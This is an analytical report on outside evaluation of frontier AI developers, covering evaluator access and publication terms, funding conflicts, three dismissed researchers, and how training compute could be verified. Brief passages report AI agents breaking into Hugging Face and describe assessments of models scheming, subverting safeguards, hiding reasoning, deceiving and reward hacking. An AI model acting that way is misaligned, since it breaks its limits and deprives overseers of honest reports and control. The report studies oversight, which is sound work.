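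Little of this work is assurance in the accountants' sense, although some of it comes close.

### OpenAI's earlier contracts

Before the autumn of 2026, developers mainly brought in outsiders to measure what a model could do and to look for safety gaps their staff had missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for such work. Some outside teams tested models with their own methods, and others reviewed OpenAI's methods. OpenAI also asked experts to try tasks from their fields with the model and answer surveys about how much it had helped.

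The reviews of methods come closest to assurance, since the outsiders examine OpenAI's own claim instead of making a new measurement. For example, OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if somebody retrained it to do harm. It did the retraining itself and showed outsiders its methods and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But assurance also requires a conclusion on whether the result is right, which recommendations for improving the test don't provide.

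OpenAI offers to compensate every assessor with money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that this compensation never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest, paying for favorable findings. But an assessor may still hope for another contract the next year, and in DeAngelo's account of auditors, this expected future income weakens independence.

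Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released define confidential information broadly, including the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the contract's terms. One excerpt lets assessors use their work in research only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. Another is looser and exempts results obtained with publicly available versions of a model.

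Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model the developer plans to release in May gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. Under terms like these, the evaluator would need the developer's permission to warn anyone in March, when a warning could still affect the release.

These terms were still in use in June 2026. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence, disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A legal team might need to protect trade secrets, but a communications team normally looks after a company's image. METR at least told readers about the approval requirement, whereas readers of an audit report usually learn less about the client's comments on the draft.

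### Anthropic's three tiers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to let outsiders work inside their offices and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do so.

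Anthropic gave details on 15 October in a post called "An update on independent evaluators". According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The evaluators can challenge these publicly.
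- Those in the third have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

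UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic may ask METR to remove the same three kinds of information from a report. Both accounts could be right, since six people with broad access to a company's systems will probably see some customer data by accident. The difference matters most for model architecture, because an evaluator who has seen a design choice that makes a model harder to monitor can take it into account even if the published report can't mention it.

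Anthropic compared METR's work inside the company to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. The comparison fits better on access, because Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks.

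SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic published in August, after a pilot review of the previous report. This work resembles assurance because SecureBio examines a document that Anthropic wrote, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. It is sensible to start with limited access and rights, for example to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets, but Anthropic will then decide whether to expand them just after reading what SecureBio wrote about it. Under the accountants' code, this would be a self-interest threat even if no money were involved. Anthropic could reduce the threat by publishing its conditions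 for the expansion beforehand, or by letting someone else judge whether SecureBio had met them.

The third named partner is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator. The two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, but the plan covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. A large consultancy is less likely than a small nonprofit to depend on one developer for its survival. But it may have other business with the developer, or may advise clients on whether to buy the developer's products, so a reader would need to know about the whole relationship, not just the testing fee.

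### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Each agreement has its own terms.

**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against the people who train and use them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's post:

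- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own safeguards or those of later models.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about it, someone could detect the reasoning.

This arrangement is closer in form to assurance than any other embedded arrangement at either company, because it starts from definite claims and ends with published conclusions on them. The third claim is also about completeness, so to support it Apollo would need to know that the records of internal use contain every attempt, or at least that the monitoring would have caught one.

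Apollo may see only information relevant to the agreed claims, for specific models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

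Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It may still tell readers that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions.

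There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and accountants also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. But an accountant who can't get that confirmation has to consider giving no conclusion. Apollo's readers will have to decide how much a refused attestation matters without knowing what it was about.

Apollo and OpenAI have previously worked together to test OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme and to study how models behave when they know they are being tested. This experience gives Apollo's team a head start in a short pilot, but it also creates a familiarity threat, and perhaps a self-review threat wherever the new assessment relies on the joint work.

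**Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training by a trick the developer did not intend). They will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce warns that this is not comparable to an employee's access.

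OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the results, which gives OpenAI a small reputational reason not to refuse unreasonably.

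Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models.

The second restriction could hide the most important findings. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch eight of ten deceptive answers from a released model but only three of ten from a newer internal one. Transluce could publish the first result but not the second, even though the second would be better evidence of future risks. A developer may even keep a model internal because it behaves badly, in which case the restriction would limit what the public learns about the model that most needs checking.

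The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. The committee resembles a company's audit committee, the group of directors that deals with the financial auditor. It helps readers only if its members act on the findings and disputes they receive.

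**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle that METR will assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not settled the scope.

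**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. By the accountants' definitions, this is mostly consulting. An outsider who helps fix a training run would face a self-review threat if it later vouched for the resulting model. Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but having such a rich potential buyer still makes it harder for Goodfire to appear independent.

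### Does this amount to an employee's access?

Critics think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values conversations with staff because they show outsiders questions they hadn't thought to ask. Thezvi adds that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

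Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article's account of the terms largely matches what the assessors have published.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on what matters most for the safety claims under assessment.

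Both descriptions can be true, because access can be deep but narrow. An outsider with training data, intermediate versions of a model and its private reasoning can test a specific claim thoroughly, yet might never learn about a problem in another team's project. The terms therefore suit Apollo's question about a particular training run better than a question such as "Has this company had any serious safety failures this year?"

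Six METR employees with access to most of Anthropic's internal systems are better placed to answer the second kind of question. But this free access applies to only one outside evaluator. SecureBio has less freedom to publish than Apollo or Transluce.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR examine some of their internal work for its Frontier Risk Report, a study of whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and reviewed non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control.

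An advantage of a joint report over four separate ones is that METR could ask all four companies the same questions, so a company that refused to answer would look worse than its rivals. Each company could still keep inconvenient evidence out of the public version unless that evidence was already public.

Elon Musk's company xAI has given METR free access to its models but did not take part in that report. All three companies have signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent evaluation.

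### Who funds the evaluators?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and has never taken funding from AI companies. According to its page, it is funded by donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some support from the British government's AI Security Institute. It cannot accept donations from, or directed by, employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced AI models.

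METR accepts free tokens from AI developers and describes the amount as significant. Tokens are the units in which developers charge for using their models. METR uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to find the money to buy tokens or do less work.

Access matters more than tokens, because donations can't replace it. METR's website lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator that fell out with OpenAI could still test its released products as an ordinary customer, but would lose access to unreleased versions, versions without safety filters, and the model's raw chain of thought.

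METR doesn't depend on developers' money, which removes one incentive to be lenient, but it still has an incentive to protect its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters, saying that evaluators have very privileged access and "they know that it comes at a cost".

Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Other assessors accept OpenAI's standing offer of payment. Refusing payment limits how many organisations can do this work, since each one has to find a donor. It can also make assessors dependent on the donor instead, and a foundation that cares strongly about catastrophic risk may prefer evaluators who find some. This is a smaller problem for readers of a reassuring report, since the donor's bias would favour alarming findings.

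### The argument over publication

While Amodei and Altman were publicly promising outsiders control over their own findings, both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Reuters reported this in October in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that published findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take what they had learned to a rival.

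According to the same people, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators, and a week later it announced the agreement with METR.

Anthropic disputed the report's account of some of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

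In these replies, the developers deny less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and its first tier includes them. OpenAI's reply does describe a change from its 2025 terms, under which it reviewed and approved publications. But even without approval rights over a whole text, a developer can restrict what is published if it can decide which facts are confidential. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but they have more serious effects when the confidential facts are about danger.

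The hardest cases are those in which a trade secret is also evidence of risk. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train its models, but the method makes their reasoning unreadable. A regulator would want to know about that side effect, even though the method itself would be valuable to a rival. An evaluator could report the side effect without describing the method, but the evaluator and the developer might disagree about how much a rival could infer from the report.

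The developers also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Large accounting firms audit competitors by keeping their teams separate, so a ban on whole organisations would be unusually strict. It would also reduce evaluators' bargaining power, because there are only a few leading developers and an evaluator limited to one would have no other to work for if it lost that client. With observers present, employees with doubts about a product would be less likely to voice them to evaluators, since they would be speaking in front of a manager.

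"Our approach to working with AI companies", which the evaluator METR published on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, proposes that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish in good time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that the report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limits of the work. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter with similar minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation.

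OpenAI had published its own principles in September. It wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts. Under the principles, assessors would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers routinely give companies this time so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay makes less sense for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a misleading test score.

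An evaluator may also hold back without being asked. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents.

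This is probably the clearest evidence that access can influence even evaluators who take no money. METR and Redwood considered both their own and the public's interest in future investigations, and they told readers so, which few auditors would do. A government inspector with the right to enter would not have needed to weigh future access.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

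Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

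Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, though she did not tie her own dismissal to evaluators in the same way.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*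 quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter as saying the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee could have passed on secrets that METR had no need to know, but a company could also apply a vague confidentiality rule strictly to people it finds troublesome. Either way, an OpenAI employee who reads about the case has a reason to tell evaluators less, especially if the company hasn't explained what employees may share.

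The November agreements make it clearer who may talk to assessors, because they name the employees. That protects those employees from being accused of talking when they should not have. It also makes everyone else more cautious, and the employee who knows about a problem may not be on the list. All three former employees described the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

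### What the accord and the laws require

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord does not explain how companies should conduct these evaluations. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

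A developer can therefore cite almost any outside review as evidence that it has kept its promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, because the accord requires less than Altman promised on 12 September.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons.

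Under the Code, the developer appoints the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, suitable information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A developer can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early on and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The second exception is understandable in a small market, but the developer judges who is qualified.

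The Code is stronger on what happens after a model's release. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to one with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate legally against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and they generally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The developer therefore gets time to react to a report but no right to approve it. Here too, the developer selects the evaluators, but it must publish its criteria for assessing applications.

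American states have started to regulate the evaluators themselves. California's governor signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, and Illinois lawmakers addressed it in SB 315. Lawmakers amended both California bills before passing them. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

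A system of approved certifiers or registered auditors limits who may do the work, and the risk of losing their licence could make evaluators more careful. But if a developer can choose any evaluator on the list, it can still look for the most lenient one, and official approval did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### The five decisions compared

| Arrangement | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who sets the questions and criteria? | What can the outsider see? | Who controls publication? |
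|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general terms, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment to all; some decline | Varies; outside teams can use their own methods | Mostly models ready for release, with more where OpenAI thinks it necessary | OpenAI reviews and approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens, laptops and office space | METR | Most internal systems, but not customer data, privileged information or model architecture | METR, with narrow redactions that it can question publicly |
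| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment to all assessors | Four agreed claims | Material relevant to those claims; employees whom OpenAI selects | Apollo, with redactions and the attestation rule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI's tests are the subject; Transluce judges their quality | Selected tests, transcripts and models | Transluce, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
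| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors; OpenAI gives tokens | METR, within one training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR, with protection for OpenAI's confidential information |
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice, after release | Developer, using published criteria | Access is free; other costs are for the parties to settle | Evaluator, within the systemic risks | The most capable version and one with the fewest safety measures | Evaluator, usually after a delay of no more than 30 business days |

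## Can an outsider confirm how much computing power a developer reports?

Training compute determines whether some of the main laws on advanced AI apply, so a developer close to a threshold can avoid legal duties by reporting a smaller figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that amount, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

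California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that wants to impress investors has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its training compute.

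The public report required by SB 53 must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. Each developer works out for itself whether it is above the threshold. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The European Commission can demand information from developers, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see the evidence.

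Other businesses need the figure too. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model may take on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). The guidelines offer substitute thresholds for companies that can't find out or estimate the original amount.

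### What counts as training?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, fine-tuning before release and generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. If it merges several trained models into one, it must count the training of each.

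The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used for safety tests, publicly available synthetic data, failed experiments that contribute only lessons for the staff, and the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another. For example, a developer could train a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keep it inside the company, then use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller product from it, including the compute to generate the parent's answers. The product would be below the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from the larger run.

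SB 53's rule for counting computing power is much shorter. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or distillation, and it does not specify how much error is allowed.

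The EU guidelines accept an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and still be within the margin. Some tolerance is reasonable because developers may have to estimate the total before training ends, and they must document their method and assumptions. But an assurer would probably treat even a 2% error as material if it moved a model across a legal threshold.

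### Two calculations, two answers

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 8 × 10¹¹ parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would therefore take about 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

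The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose the same developer's records show that 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 45% utilisation. The total is then about 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The first answer is below California's threshold and the second is above it, although they differ by only about 20%, which is within the margin the Commission allows.

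Part of the gap may be simple error. At 38% utilisation, the hardware total would also be below 10²⁶. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at about 30–50%. The Commission assumes 50% in its example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train. At 30% utilisation, that model's total would be 40% lower, so a wrong guess about utilisation alone can push an estimate outside the 30% margin.

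The first formula can be off by more than that. It works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those parameters. If the example model used 10¹¹ parameters per token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the earlier figure.

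The gap can also consist of real computing that the first formula omits. The developer's chips might have divided their time like this:

| Activity | FLOP | Count under the EU guidelines? | Count under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Later reinforcement learning | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Unclear |
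| An abandoned run whose results nobody used | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | Unclear |
| Safety tests | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Probably not |

The EU total is 1.05 × 10²⁶. For California, the developer could count only the two activities that SB 53 clearly covers and report 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Including the synthetic data would put the total above the threshold. The developer could choose the lower total without falsifying anything, so an assurer would have to determine what the law requires the developer to count before checking any records.

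California may make it easier for outsiders to confirm a developer's reported computing power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who the law covers.

### Who holds the evidence?

An assurer could draw on several kinds of record, and the developer controls the most detailed ones.

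| Evidence | Who usually controls it | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, which record each job and the chips it used | Developer | Chip-hours for each training run | Whether the developer mislabelled or deleted any jobs |
| Model files and training settings | Developer | Parameters and tokens | Abandoned attempts |
| Cloud bills | Cloud provider, with copies at the developer | Total chip-hours rented | What the chips were doing |
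| Power records | Electricity supplier or data-centre owner | Roughly how hard a site was working | Whether it was training a model or serving customers |
| Chip inventories | Owner of the chips; the chipmaker also has sales records | The most computing that was possible | How much of it went into one model |

In the example, the developer used 72 million chip-hours. A cloud provider could confirm that number, and the assurer could then calculate that the run took no more than about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total at 100% utilisation. The assurer would need the developer's own logs to calculate the actual figure.

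A developer that rents computing power from four cloud providers could give the assurer bills from only three. The assurer could check for the fourth in the developer's payment records, which its financial auditor may already have examined. Some cloud providers invest in AI developers, though, so their confirmations of how much a developer used are not always fully independent.

The power records for a run may also be spread among several companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that data centres owned by Microsoft used about 43% of the company's electricity in 2025, and that Microsoft increasingly leases space from others. For a run in a leased building, an assurer might have to ask the landlord for the records.

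### What can outsiders estimate without the developer's records?

Epoch AI estimates training compute for many models whose developers have not published it. If it can find the model's size and training data, it calculates the number of operations from them. Otherwise it uses public information about the chips and training time, and fills in the rest from similar models. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on one type of chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format and 30% utilisation to estimate 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

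If even those details are missing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off how much a model with a given score probably needed. The estimate would be too high for a developer that has found a more efficient way to train, so Epoch AI recommends comparing models of similar efficiency.

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three ratings, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. If Epoch AI put the example model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ with a "confident" rating, the interval would run from 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁶. That would be good evidence that the model is above the EU threshold, but would not help much with California's. A "speculative" rating, which Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate, would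 widen the interval to include both thresholds.

Epoch AI's database is useful for following industry trends, but it doesn't check developers' honesty. If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI enters the number as reported. The database also records fine-tuning compute separately, so its main figure for a model can be lower than the total under either law.

Outsiders disagree about whether any model has reached California's threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that none has, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* compares the threshold with Epoch AI's estimates for models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and treats the law as already covering some developers. The Brookings claim is hard to reconcile with Mondaq's statement that a significant number of developers have passed 10²⁵,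 which is only one order of magnitude below California's threshold.

The number of models to check is likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a median estimate of 81, though it warns of selection effects in the underlying data.

Another approach is to count chips as they leave the factory. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of the year. Together they were as powerful as 2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The 30,000 chips in the example are about as fast as H100s, so they would be only 1.5% of one supplier's shipments in one quarter, measured by computing power. Such estimates can show roughly how much computing the industry has, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing training run.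 They also don't separate training from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used an estimated 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, but that includes computing used to answer customers' questions.

### Can a developer prove what it trained?

Researchers have proposed technical methods that would let outsiders rely less on a developer's own reports. Much of this work is about treaties between countries that distrust each other, so it assumes a more determined cheat than most assurers expect.

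The simplest method protects records from later changes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which an engineer submits a training job to a secure system. When the job finishes, the system produces a signed list of its inputs and outputs, with a hash for each file (a short code that changes if the file changes). An outsider can use the signatures and hashes to detect tampering. The prototype handles only small tasks, such as sorting images into categories. It also can't show that the developer ran nothing outside the system.

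An outsider can also repeat part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses re-running parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the job took place. In the example, an assurer could choose 29 of the run's 2,400 hours at random and repeat them from saved copies of the model. If the developer had invented a tenth of the hours, the assurer would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one invented hour. The repeats would take about 1.2% of the original computing.

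Repeating work in this way could expose a developer that exaggerates its training compute. It is much less useful against one that wants to stay below a legal threshold, because an assurer can't repeat a run that the developer never declared.

To show that it has no undeclared runs, a developer would have to explain what all its chips were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The developer provides verified records of every job in its data centres, in a form that protects confidential details. The records must show that no job contributed to a run above the threshold, and the recorded operations must add up to the data centres' total capacity.

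The accounting would have to be very thorough. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips like those in the example for a year, which is 876 million chip-hours. If it can account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 5% could still hide a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to account for about 99.3%. The outsider would also need to know that the list of data centres was complete.

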